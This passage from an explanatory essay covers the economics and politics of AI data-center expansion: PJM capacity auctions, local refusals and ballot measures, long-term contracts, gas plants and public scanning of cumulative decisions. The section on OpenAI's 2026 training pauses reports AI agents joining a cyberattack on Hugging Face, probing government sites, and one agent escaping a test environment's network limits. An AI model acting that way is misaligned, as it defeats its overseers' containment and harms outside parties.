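Loudoun is part of the grid run by PJM Interconnection, which covers all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Power plants in the region earn money from the electricity they sell, but PJM also arranges payment for capacity, which is a promise to be available in a future year when demand is at its highest. It buys these promises in an auction, which works roughly as follows:

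1. PJM forecasts the highest demand for a year that runs from June to May, and adds a reserve. The forecast includes data centers that utilities expect to be open by then.
2. Plant owners offer capacity and name a price.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough. The last offer it accepts sets the price for all the others, unless a lack of power lines splits the region into areas with different prices.
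4. PJM charges the companies that supply customers, mainly according to how much those customers use at peak times, and the companies pass the cost on in their bills.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the region needs 100,000 MW and the highest bid PJM accepts from a power plant is $100 per megawatt per day. Customers pay $10 million a day. PJM then expects 5,000 MW of new data centers, and the next-lowest bids are $300. Every plant now gets $300, so the total rises to $31.5 million a day. If the data centers open on time, they pay $1.5 million of that and everyone else pays $30 million, three times as much as before. If the data centers never open, the other customers pay all $31.5 million.

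A household in Ohio can therefore pay more for electricity because developers plan to build in Virginia. The staff who checked building plans in Loudoun had no reason to think about Ohio's bills and no authority over them.

### The market monitor's estimates

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, has estimated how much data centers add to auction costs. It removes existing and expected data centers from an auction's demand forecast and calculates what the auction would have cost without them. The table gives its estimates in billions of dollars. RTO Insider reported the first, the trade publication Utility Dive the next two, and Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026) the last.

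| Year of supply | Total cost | Without data centers | Added by data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| 2026–27 | 16.1 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| 2027–28 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| 2028–29 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| Total | 63.6 | 34.2 | 29.4 |

The amount added has fallen each year, but PJM limited prices in at least two of these auctions, which held down the total. So the decline doesn't mean data centers are becoming less of a strain.

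Of the $6.5 billion in added cost for 2027–28, about $6.2 billion was for data centers that hadn't been built when PJM held the auction, according to Utility Dive. Over the first three auctions, expected growth accounted for $21.3 billion of the $23.1 billion. RTO Insider's article argues that much of this cost may be unnecessary, because most of the projects with pending connection requests may never get power. Utilities have to guess which ones will, and customers pay for capacity based on those guesses.

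Removing 5,000 MW of air conditioners from PJM's forecast would have lowered the price as much as removing 5,000 MW of data centers, so in one sense all customers cause the high price together. The monitor singles out data centers because it considers their growth the "primary reason" for the shortage. Its calculation assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers without data centers, but after several years of low prices, some owners would probably have closed their plants, which would have pushed prices up again. The estimates are therefore more convincing for a single auction than for four added together.

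The effect on customers is noticeable but not enormous. From January to July 2026, data centers' effect on capacity costs made up $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9%, of the wholesale price of power in PJM (Utility Dive (2026)). A household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $8.40 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount. Some suppliers pass on less, or pass it on later. The figure excludes any effect data centers have on the price of electricity itself or the cost of power lines.

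High capacity prices are supposed to bring in new power plants by making them more profitable, but so far supply has fallen further behind. In the auction for 2026–27, PJM bought about 210 MW less than its reserve target, and a year later the gap was about 6,520 MW (Utility Dive, 2026). *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, an August 2026 review by New Jersey's utility regulator, found that obstacles outside the market were keeping new supply from arriving as fast as demand requires (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026). PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030. If builders can't add plants quickly at any price, the auction mostly moves money from customers to the owners of existing plants.

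### Refusals accumulate as well

The Data Center Watch project, run by the research firm 10a Labs, counted 48 data center projects that local opposition blocked or stalled in 2025. Together they were worth $156 billion, according to *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and there were more than 20 in the first three months of 2026. By then 188 opposition groups were active in 40 states.

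The $156 billion is the announced value of the projects, and a stalled project may still go ahead. Refusals can also fail to stop a project. In Saline, Michigan, where Stargate has a site, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later.

Loudoun's neighbors have also become less willing to approve data centers. In July 2026, supervisors in Prince William County voted 8-0 against a plan to build 43 million square feet of data centers on nearly 2,000 acres close to the Loudoun border. WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* called the vote a rarity. In September the same board unanimously ended automatic approvals for data centers (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). A month later Amazon gave up its plan, opposed by residents and elected officials,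 to build data centers on a former university campus in Ashburn (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

Local officials have less control over projects already in the queue. Stafford County, farther south, adopted stricter rules and has received no new applications since September 2025. In June 2026 it still had 16 projects at some stage, 11 of them under review, and county leaders said they couldn't lawfully halt those reviews (Potomac Local News, 2026). One Prince William supervisor, Kenny Boddye, has asked the state to give counties explicit authority to defer decisions on data centers while they study water, power and air quality. Kiser (2026) reports in *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects* that Spotsylvania County wanted a statewide moratorium.

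### The ballots of November 3

In the November 2026 elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Supporters of restrictions won all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters there banned data centers that use more than 25 MW in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, and banned all data centers in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

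The 40 measures tracked in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) include size limits, votes on the zoning of particular sites, agreements with developers and nonbinding advisory questions, so they can't all be counted as bans. A "yes" restricted data centers in some places and allowed them in others, so the tracker sorts the results by their effect before comparing them. The towns weren't a random sample, because a question is more likely to reach the ballot where people have already organized against a project, and a town content with its data center has little reason to hold a vote.

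Polls nevertheless suggest that opposition is widespread. Lichtenberg cites a Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center in their community, more than would oppose a nuclear plant. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers.

Voters' reasons were mostly local. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control. Trapnell adds water and noise. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes utility bills and pollution and notes that Black environmental organizations had been fighting such projects for years. None of these reasons concerns how fast AI should advance or who should own it. A voter in Piqua could use a chatbot every day,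 want American companies to build the best AI in the world, and still vote against a data center there.

### Taxes, jobs and new promises

Builders reply that data centers pay for a great deal, and Loudoun is their best example. The industry brings in about $1 billion in tax revenue there, according to EcoPortal, and Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building* credits data centers with making Loudoun one of the richest counties in the United States. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that the county's pause could lead to lawsuits and lost jobs and investment.

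The tax argument is strong for the county that hosts the buildings, which helps explain why Loudoun approved so many. It is weaker for the region, where many people pay the costs without receiving the tax revenue. At $10.48 per megawatt-hour, a household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month pays about $100 a year toward the capacity cost of data centers, whether it is in Loudoun or in an Ohio town that has banned them, but only the Loudoun household benefits from Loudoun's tax revenue. Some places offer tax breaks to attract data centers, which reduces what the hosts receive. Data centers also create jobs, but most construction work ends when the building opens, and even supporters of Meta's huge Louisiana campus expected no more than 500 permanent jobs.

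Two days after the election, OpenAI published a set of promises to the communities where it builds. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reports that the company repeated an earlier pledge to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need. It also promised to:

- provide financial guarantees that protect other customers if a project is late or canceled;
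- reduce its power use when demand is very high;
- stop asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, except to protect security information and trade secrets;
- publish construction plans and noise estimates before work begins, and set out the terms for each site in a "local compact".

OpenAI asked lawmakers to require some of these practices, which would also bind its competitors. On the same day, Google made a similar promise about electricity costs for a data center in Wyoming, and the AI company Anthropic had made one in February.

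The promise on cancellations addresses the risk that industrial customers in Louisiana were worried about. But paying for its own power and power lines would not necessarily protect other customers from higher capacity prices. In the invented auction, the data centers pay their full share of $1.5 million a day, but the higher price still costs everyone else an extra $20 million. The promise to use less power at peak times could do much more to prevent that increase. If the data centers could reliably switch off all 5,000 MW when demand was highest, PJM would not need to buy extra capacity for them, and the price would stay at $100. OpenAI has agreed to let the utility cut the supply to Project Camellia in Georgia by up to 1,000 MW, almost a third of the total, at such times.

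According to Radar Digital, the promises apply to future campuses that OpenAI will own and operate. They may not automatically apply to OpenAI's largest campus, in Pike County, Ohio, because SB Energy will own and operate it.

### Does a refusal reduce the total or move it?

On November 4, the day after the election, OpenAI's executives discussed whether to revise the computing capacity they expected for 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Radar Digital summarizes. Candidates who favored moratoriums or stricter conditions had won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where OpenAI has large projects. The report relied on one unnamed source, and OpenAI had announced no cuts, delays or cancellations.

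If OpenAI lowers its plans for 2027, the ballot measures can't be the whole reason. Large campuses usually take two years or more to build, so nearly everything due to open in 2027 was already under construction when people voted. New local restrictions would mainly affect capacity due in 2028 or later. The newly elected officials could affect capacity sooner if they delayed permits or grid connections for partly built sites.

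So far, refusals seem to have moved data centers more than they have reduced the number built. A company that a town turns down can often find another site, just as the Abilene expansion found another tenant. Lichtenberg writes that a blocked permit is "a routing problem, not a stop sign" to the largest companies, and estimates that blocked projects come to between 8% and 20% of one year's capital spending. In May 2026, after the record quarter for cancellations, Moody's raised its forecast of that spending and considered the shortage of chips and memory a tighter limit than local opposition. Higher memory prices may explain part of the increase, but the companies clearly weren't cutting back.

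A developer refused by one town can build elsewhere only while other suitable towns remain. Suppose developers want 20 sites, and 100 counties each have enough land and power for one. If 80 counties refuse, developers can still build all 20, though they may have to pay more and accept worse sites. If 90 refuse, they can build only ten. The first 80 refusals affect where developers build and how much they pay, but don't reduce the number of sites built. Nobody knows how many suitable places the United States has left, but power shortages have already reduced the number, so each refusal probably matters more than it did in 2022. A statewide restriction would matter much more than a restriction by one town.

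Moving a project can also change what powers it. A company that can't get a grid connection may burn gas on the site, as Vantage did in Loudoun. A company that expects local opposition may look for federal land. OpenAI's Ohio campus is on federal land in Pike County. None of the nine towns that Trapnell lists is in that county, so a 25 MW limit in Defiance or Sunbury has no effect there.

Refusals, like approvals, can therefore add up to a result that nobody chose. Each town decides whether it wants a data center, and developers build where towns approve or where nobody raises the question. The total built might hardly change, while the data centers end up in places with weaker rules, less organized residents or a greater need for tax revenue. The ballot in Piqua gave voters no say in that wider outcome.

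## Do these commitments add up to a choice of trajectory?

Louisiana's commissioners vote on gas plants, Loudoun's supervisors vote on land, and Alphabet's executives approve contracts for servers. None of them has authority over how much computing AI uses in total. Some of their decisions would be far harder to reverse than others. The table compares the seven cases as they stood in early December 2026.

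| Case | Who decided | What accumulated | What stopping would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | OpenAI and its partners, with the president's public support | Contracts for more than 10 GW, plus about 8 GW in Ohio; about 1 GW operating | Exit terms are mostly unpublished; the Ohio lease lasts 20 years |
| Leases and purchases | Executives of five companies, each for their own | About $1.27 trillion of rent on unfinished buildings, plus purchase contracts | Most of the money is due either way; Alphabet's supply contracts run through 2032, and Oracle's last leases could run until 2048 |
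| Chip orders | Nvidia, its customers and its suppliers | $390 billion of supply commitments at Nvidia and up to $118 billion of guarantees | Several years of payments; installed chips last four to six years |
| Louisiana | Five elected commissioners | Three approved gas plants and seven awaiting a vote | The commission can still refuse the seven; the first three may run for 30 years, twice as long as Meta's contract |
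| Government pledges | Trump by executive order, EU governments by regulation | Faster permits, federal land and €1 billion of EU money | A new president could revoke the order in a day but would inherit agreements made under it; the EU can still stop at little cost |
| Ireland | Grid companies, one connection at a time, and then the regulator | 23% of the country's metered electricity | The regulator restricted new connections within six months of a warning, but consumption kept growing for at least four years |
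| Local approvals | County boards, their staff and voters | More than 250 data centers in Loudoun County | A county can pause new applications, but protected projects go ahead |

Louisiana comes closest to a decision by accumulation in the strict sense. The commission has authority over all ten gas plants, which total about 7.5 GW, but has taken them up in two parts. Ireland fitted the definition until 2021, when the regulator considered the total after a warning from EirGrid. Stargate fits poorly because OpenAI openly chose its size. The five companies' contracts are harder to classify. Only a legislature could claim authority over their sum, so no official neglected a duty to examine it. Governments openly chose to build, but neither Washington nor Brussels chose an amount.

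The cost of stopping also depends on when the project stops and who pays. A buyer owes the most just after signing, when nearly all the payments are still to come. Stopping then costs everyone else the least, because nobody has yet poured concrete or made chips for the project.

### Capacity, power and ownership

A large increase in computing capacity by about 2030 is close to settled. Builders are at work on most of the Stargate sites, and companies have ordered chips years ahead. Lenders could still slow the projects that lack funding. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, but still expects the data centers to be built, only later.

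Capacity in the late 2030s is much less settled. Every chip now in use will have worn out by then, and companies have signed contracts for few of the replacements. The contracts therefore commit the world to a steep rise in capacity but not to maintaining it at its peak.

Power plants last longer. The gas plants planned for four campuses, in Louisiana, Ohio, Texas and Kentucky, total about 21 GW. State officials have approved less than a quarter of that, about 4.8 GW in Louisiana and Texas, and the rest is still only planned. Once a plant is running, though, its construction is already paid for, so a cleaner competitor has to cost less than the gas plant's fuel and upkeep alone.

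More renewable energy may not solve the problem by itself. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a government that decides how much renewable capacity to provide for AI and a developer that then decides how capable a system to build. In the model, the energy required grows with capability raised to the power 1 + α, where α is zero or more. If α is 1, doubling capability takes four times the energy.

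The result depends on how much more customers will pay for a more capable system. If they would pay at least four times as much for twice the capability, the developer builds the most capable system it can and burns fossil fuel for whatever power renewables don't cover. Extra wind and solar power can then support more AI without replacing the fossil fuel. If customers would pay only three times as much, energy costs limit what the developer builds, and the government can add enough renewable capacity to supply all the power.

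Gui and Dai think value may keep up with energy for developers near today's frontier. Their main model covers a single period, so it doesn't account for the fact that a gas plant can run for decades. It therefore probably overstates how easy it would be to stop powering AI with gas after a building boom.

Ownership has settled within a small group of very large companies, but that group could still narrow. When Microsoft took OpenAI's place at Abilene and in Norway, the machines stayed within the group. Guarantees could make it smaller. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that a guarantor can gain rights to the capacity as well as take on a risk of loss, and cites Google's backing for leases on Kentucky data centers that the AI company Anthropic will use. In a slump, the weaker companies might therefore lose their data centers to the stronger ones.

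It's much harder to predict which large company will control a given site in 2035. A government could also use competition law to change who controls the site without moving any machines, but it couldn't change the site's power supply that way.

### The case for lock-in

The argument from outstanding obligations is that companies will finish what they have signed for because stopping would save them so little. This requires the contracts to be firm, and at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at least nine-tenths of the reported amounts appear to be. But the contracts don't oblige the companies to use what they pay for. Alphabet could leave its servers switched off, though that would be strange while the servers earned more than their electricity cost. The argument also weakens each year as the contracts run down, unless the companies keep signing new ones.

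Power plants are a longer-lasting case if someone builds them and they are still the cheapest choice when the first customer's contract ends. The three plants approved in Louisiana meet the first condition, or soon will. In its own defense, Entergy says it expects its other customers to need those plants in the 2040s, which would meet the second.

A company that withdraws may not reduce the total build-out, because another can take its place. Others did so at Abilene and Narvik, which had power, but none has so far at Loughton, which does not yet have it. Replacement helps the build-out continue when one company changes its mind, but not if all the large buyers lose interest together.

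Many people would also lose money or influence if construction stopped. Nvidia has parts on order and guarantees outstanding, and Loudoun County collects about $1 billion a year in tax revenue from data centers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that cloud companies have a reason to encourage demand whether computing stays scarce or gets cheaper, because they control the supply if it is scarce and can sell more AI at lower cost if it gets cheaper. Jedlička imagines workers, suppliers and investors who depend on AI forming a political bloc to defend its expansion.

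An interest in continuing locks nothing in until the people who hold it gain power over decisions. Louisiana offers some evidence that this happens, because an Entergy executive helped write motions that the commissioners voted on. Loudoun offers evidence against it, because its supervisors voted seven to one for a pause even though the county had more to lose than almost anywhere else.

Like contracts and buildings, institutions and regulation can make a course hard to leave, but their effects would not appear in a company's accounts or end with a lease. Schön and colleagues describe a cognitive and institutional form of lock-in, in which universities, standards bodies and researchers organize their work around systems that need enormous amounts of computing, so frugal alternatives get less attention. They add that regulation can also cause lock-in, because nobody has an incentive to design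 something fundamentally different if officials look only at AI's direct use of energy and water.

Customers may become dependent too, though for now they are freer than their suppliers. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. The journalist Jeremy Kahn observed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that Anthropic owes billions for computing while its customers can leave at any time. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) suggests that this freedom may shrink, because a company that writes its software with one supplier's AI can come to depend on that AI for every later change to the software. This argument is theoretical and isn't backed by measurements. It also concerns dependence on a particular supplier, and a customer who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI barely changes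 the total demand for computing.

Herrera (2026) argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that finance and infrastructure can expand faster than governments respond, until the course is locked in. Herrera offers a framework and does not test it, but events in Louisiana are consistent with it. In December 2025 Commissioner Lewis proposed setting general terms for large new customers, and the commission postponed the proposal at least twice. Nvidia's supply commitments grew almost eightfold from October 2025 to November 2026, though higher memory prices account for part of the increase.

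### Accumulating harm and accumulating contracts

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a distinction that helps in judging which commitments matter most. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Most writers on AI have pictured a decisive catastrophe, which an extremely capable AI system causes abruptly. Kasirzadeh also describes an accumulative path, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, security breaches and mass unemployment. These weaken society and reinforce one another until a further shock brings an irreversible collapse. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

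People who check each of these commitments separately can miss a danger in the total. That warning carries over even though a data center contract isn't a disruption of this kind, and a country can build too many gas plants without coming near collapse. In Ireland, for example, the blackout risk comes from the data centers' combined demand, not from any one of them.

People who fear a decisive catastrophe will care most about how fast AI abilities advance, and especially about whether a company can stop training a dangerous system in time. Those who fear an accumulative one will care more about how widely people use AI and how much they depend on it. On this view, the leases and power plants matter more because they support the large amounts of computing that make wide use possible, and a pause in training does little to help.

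Jedlička criticizes scenarios including Kasirzadeh's for leaving out opposition, which new technologies have often provoked. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The local votes against data centers in November 2026 are a broadly similar form of resistance, but so far this resistance has mostly moved data centers elsewhere. Jedlička's objection counts against lock-in only if resistance spreads until developers run out of suitable places, or wins over a state or national government.

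### The case against lock-in

Companies can renegotiate contracts, and in a slump many of them probably would, but the seven cases offer little evidence of this. OpenAI had not signed for the Abilene expansion when it withdrew, and Nvidia cut its Ohio guarantee before anyone signed it. Both examples show that companies can change their plans before signing. To learn how flexible signed contracts are, we would need to see a large buyer ask to be released from one it could no longer use.

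Renegotiation also works best early. If Alphabet persuaded a supplier to cancel servers it had not yet made, there would be less computing capacity. But if Meta persuaded Entergy to accept lower payments in 2035, the gas plants would still be there, and Entergy would look for someone else to pay for them.

Defenders add that computing capacity can serve many uses. A data center built to train chatbots can answer customers' questions, search for new drugs or forecast the weather, provided the users will pay at least the running costs. Nvidia relied on this when it argued that another tenant could use the Ohio campus. This flexibility is a good reason to expect smaller losses for investors, but it only partly answers the concern about lock-in. The machines' purpose can change, but a site that suits many customers is more likely to stay open whatever happens to the first one, which makes it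 harder to reduce the number of machines and the power plants that supply them.

Some people take comfort from earlier booms. Investors in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s lost heavily, yet trains still run on much of the track they paid for. Telephone and internet companies laid far too much fiber-optic cable around 2000. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that the cable eventually proved useful, although the companies had often financed it badly and built it at the wrong time. The dot-com collapse in the same period also left room for new ideas. *Maybe there is no AI bubble* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) mentions Wikipedia, along with less welcome successors such as surveillance technology.

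The comparison works only if the assets outlast the bust. Fiber and railway track can sit unused for years and still be useful, but AI chips can't, and chips and related equipment make up about three-quarters of the cost of a data center. After a crash, a later generation would inherit the land, buildings, power lines and power plants, but most of the money would have been spent on machines that were nearly worn out. The investment is also larger relative to the economy this time. Parekh puts investment in AI at 3.6% of American economic output, compared with peaks of 2.2% for railroads and 1.1% for the internet and telecommunications.

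The usefulness of leftover infrastructure is a better argument against the charge of waste than against the charge of lock-in. Railways are a standard example of path dependence, as Jedlička points out. Parliament settled a contest between rival track widths with the Gauge Act of 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width displace more than twenty others. Engineers worked within those choices for generations, though the tracks were useful throughout. Useful leftovers also don't make up for what people went without in the meantime. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that engineers, land, water and electrical equipment devoted to AI are unavailable for other purposes.

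Kayser-Bril doubts that AI will follow the dot-com pattern. He thinks governments might rescue the data centers because AI is useful for surveillance, and that AI might then become as hard to avoid as cars did in central Europe after the 1930s, once officials had built highways and removed the alternatives. This remains a conjecture, because no government has yet had to decide whether to rescue the industry.

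Lindblom's defense of small steps is the most general argument against lock-in. He thought officials who moved in small steps could learn from the results of similar past steps and did not have to predict the distant future. They could compare the result of each step with what they had expected, and often correct a mistake quickly with the next step.

The defense holds only if results arrive before the next decision and that decision can still repair the damage. Chips meet both conditions fairly well. Their owners decide every few years whether to buy more, and by then they know what the last set earned. But in Louisiana, the commissioners plan to vote on seven more gas plants about two years before any of the first three opens, so they won't yet know what the plants will do to customers' bills or how much power Meta will really use.

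Ireland falls between the two. The regulator replaced its 2021 restrictions with new rules in 2025, which is the sort of correction Lindblom had in mind, but consumption nearly doubled in the meantime.

### Two pauses with the data centers in place

A computing contract commits a company to a pace of AI progress only if the company has to use the machines to train better models. Twice in 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training although its data centers were in place.

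OpenAI disclosed the earlier pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had halted reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release. The two main reasons it gave were its AI agents' involvement in a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the statement. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

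OpenAI announced the second pause on September 25 and ended it at the start of October. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, says that an AI agent had escaped the network restrictions of a test environment on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models, and said it would abandon the training run in question and start a new one. ChatGPT remained available to the public. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed after it tightened security and cut off internet access for its most advanced training.

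These pauses are direct evidence that a company with enormous computing contracts can choose to stop training for a while. OpenAI also now uses some of the computing capacity it has bought to monitor AI systems instead of improving them. It estimates that its new monitoring systems use about 20% as much computing as the work they monitor.

The evidence covers only short interruptions, however. OpenAI could go on selling its existing products, and neither pause lasted long enough for a competitor to take many of its customers. OpenAI also kept expanding. On August 17, the day before it published its account of the first pause, companies signed the $105 billion guarantee for its Ohio campus. The guarantee is compatible with the pauses, since the first buildings there are due in 2028, but it suggests that OpenAI treats the pace of training and the amount of computing as separate questions.

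Reversing these commitments also might not settle the course of AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several ways for AI to become more capable. Developers can use more computing and data or find more efficient methods, or AI systems can take over more of the research. A government that stopped every unfinished data center might therefore slow progress without ending it. If AI-run research turned out to be very productive, existing machines could be enough for rapid advances.

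### Would the payments make a long pause harder?

By September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea of "putting on brakes" because he wanted to keep America's lead over China. The companies' contracts could also hinder a slowdown, particularly a pause of a year or more.

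Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. On his reading of the filing, Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. The filing doesn't show that the commitments cause this reluctance to slow down alone, because fear of competitors would be enough to explain it.

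An invented example helps separate the two. A developer earns $50 billion a year from AI services, owes $30 billion for computing and has $10 billion in other costs. If it stops training for a year while its rivals continue, some customers leave for better models and its revenue falls to $30 billion. The table shows the result in billions of dollars.

| Situation | Revenue | Computing | Other costs | Result |
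|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 50 | 30 | 10 | +10 |
| It pauses alone and owes all the computing payments | 30 | 30 | 10 | −10 |
| It pauses alone but can cancel half the computing | 30 | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| All developers pause together | 50 | 30 | 10 | +10 |

A developer with firm contracts loses money on a pause it could otherwise afford, but only if it pauses alone. If every developer pauses, customers have no better model to switch to. The developer owes the contract payments whether it trains new models or serves customers with old ones, so the payments create pressure to earn enough revenue to cover them, but no direct reason to train.

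A joint pause gets harder if the payments are due to grow. Suppose the developer has signed for more data centers, and two years into the pause its computing bill doubles to $60 billion. If revenue is still $50 billion, it loses $20 billion a year even though no rival has overtaken it. It would avoid the loss if enough new customers wanted the existing models, since the extra machines would let it serve them. So the contracts' effect on a long pause depends a good deal on whether demand can keep growing without better AI, which nobody has tested.

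All of this is inference. No developer is publicly known to have refused or ended a pause because of what it owed for computing. If the reasoning is right, the date of a pause matters almost as much as its length. OpenAI will pay nothing for computing at its Ohio campus until the first 800 MW is ready, which it expects in 2028, and it expects the rest by 2032. On that schedule, a year without training in 2027 would end before OpenAI owed anything for the campus, but by 2031 it would already be paying for much of it.

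## How public bodies could notice a decision made in pieces

If stopping a build-out gets more expensive as campuses open, public bodies need to notice it while most of it is still only planned. Many already watch for change, a practice known as scanning. According to Saylor Academy's *The Scanning Process*, scanning is usually meant to detect important trends, situations and events and to work out what threats and opportunities they imply.

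### Why scanning misses a growing total

Trends are on that list, so scanning could in principle detect small commitments as they accumulate. But events are easier to report. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee had a specific date and involved two well-known companies, while another substation approval in Loudoun County looks much like the one before it.

Review thresholds make it harder to notice a decision made in pieces. Suppose a grid has a peak demand of 10,000 MW, and its regulator studies only new customers that want more than 100 MW. Thirty data centers of 90 MW each would add 2,700 MW, more than a quarter of the peak, and the regulator would study none of them. With a threshold of 50 MW, it would study all thirty, but if it considered each one separately, it would conclude every time that the grid could cope with another 90 MW.

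Often no office is responsible for the combined effect of many small decisions. The Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the US president on environmental policy, cites a report that the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect one mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. Bolden, in *AI's Dirty Secret*, similarly complains that data centers need approval from local boards, utilities and state regulators, with nobody to coordinate them. Bolden thinks this delays useful projects and leaves residents with the costs, so people who want to build faster also have a reason to want someone to look at the combined effect.

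### Mixed scanning as a routine

Etzioni's two cameras can be turned into an office routine. His method includes rules for dividing effort between the broad view and the close one, and for changing the division as the situation changes, as Etzioni explains. For AI, the routine might go like this:

1. Count a few totals roughly. These could be computing capacity (contracted, under construction and operating), the fuels that power it, the share that the largest owners hold, and the payments due in each future year.
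2. Repeat each count often enough to catch a large change. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so an annual count could miss a doubling. Power plants take years to build, and a yearly count of them is enough.
3. Set a trigger, which is a level of some total, fixed in advance, that obliges a named body to review the whole.
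4. When a total reaches its trigger, look closely at the part that grew. Find out who signed, what they would owe if they stopped, and whether anyone else could supply the same service.
5. Put the total to somebody with authority over it, along with at least one different course.
6. After the decision, set the next trigger and move staff back to the rough counts.

The US government already does some of this in other fields. *Policy Adoption*, a textbook chapter, cites two examples from the scholars David Rosenbloom and Robert Kravchuk. The Council of Economic Advisers watches the whole economy and alerts the president to particular trouble spots, and agencies make five- and ten-year budget projections, which can show where a series of small annual increases is heading.

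The chapter adds that decision-makers can realistically scan more widely when they have more power to act on what they find. Loudoun's supervisors would gain little from counting data centers nationwide, since they control land use only in their own county. A state utility commission would gain more from counting all the large customers in its state.

### Environmental review and the rules against splitting

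American environmental law has tried for decades to make officials consider the combined effects of separate actions. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study these effects, compare a project with its alternatives, and publish their findings before they decide, though an agency may still choose a harmful option.

For most of the period from 1978 to 2024, regulations also required agencies to consider cumulative impact. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defined this as the effect of a project when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever undertakes them. Such an impact could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

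A developer might try to avoid a full review by dividing a project into pieces that each look harmless, which lawyers call segmentation. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes several safeguards against it. One is to ask whether a piece has independent utility, meaning it would be worth building even without the rest. Federal highway rules also require a section of road to have logical end points and not to restrict the alternatives considered. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court said an agency must consider related proposals together if they are pending before it at the same time.

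Louisiana's ten gas plants show how much these safeguards can miss. The Act doesn't bind a state commission, but even if it did, the commission could have passed both tests and still split the decision. The first three plants had independent utility because they would serve a 2.2 GW campus whether or not it grew. Meta and Entergy announced the other seven after the commissioners had approved the first three, so the two groups were never pending together. The definition of cumulative impact would have been more useful, because Meta's chief executive had already talked publicly about 5 GW, which made more plants reasonably foreseeable.

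*Kleppe* also exposed a gap in the law. The Sierra Club wanted a single review of coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The Court refused because officials had proposed individual projects and a national leasing program, but no plan for the region. The Act requires agencies to review proposals, but when small decisions add up to a larger one, nobody proposes the larger one.

Even where the rules required cumulative analysis, agencies often did it badly. *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA* (Schultz, 2012) finds that Congress always meant this analysis to be central. But *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, a handbook for agencies from the Council on Environmental Quality, reports that agencies had worked out their own methods "with mixed results". The Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for its reviewers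 (EPA, 2016) attributes the problem to the complexity of the effects, a lack of information and agencies' desire to keep their reviews narrow.

### What changed in 2025

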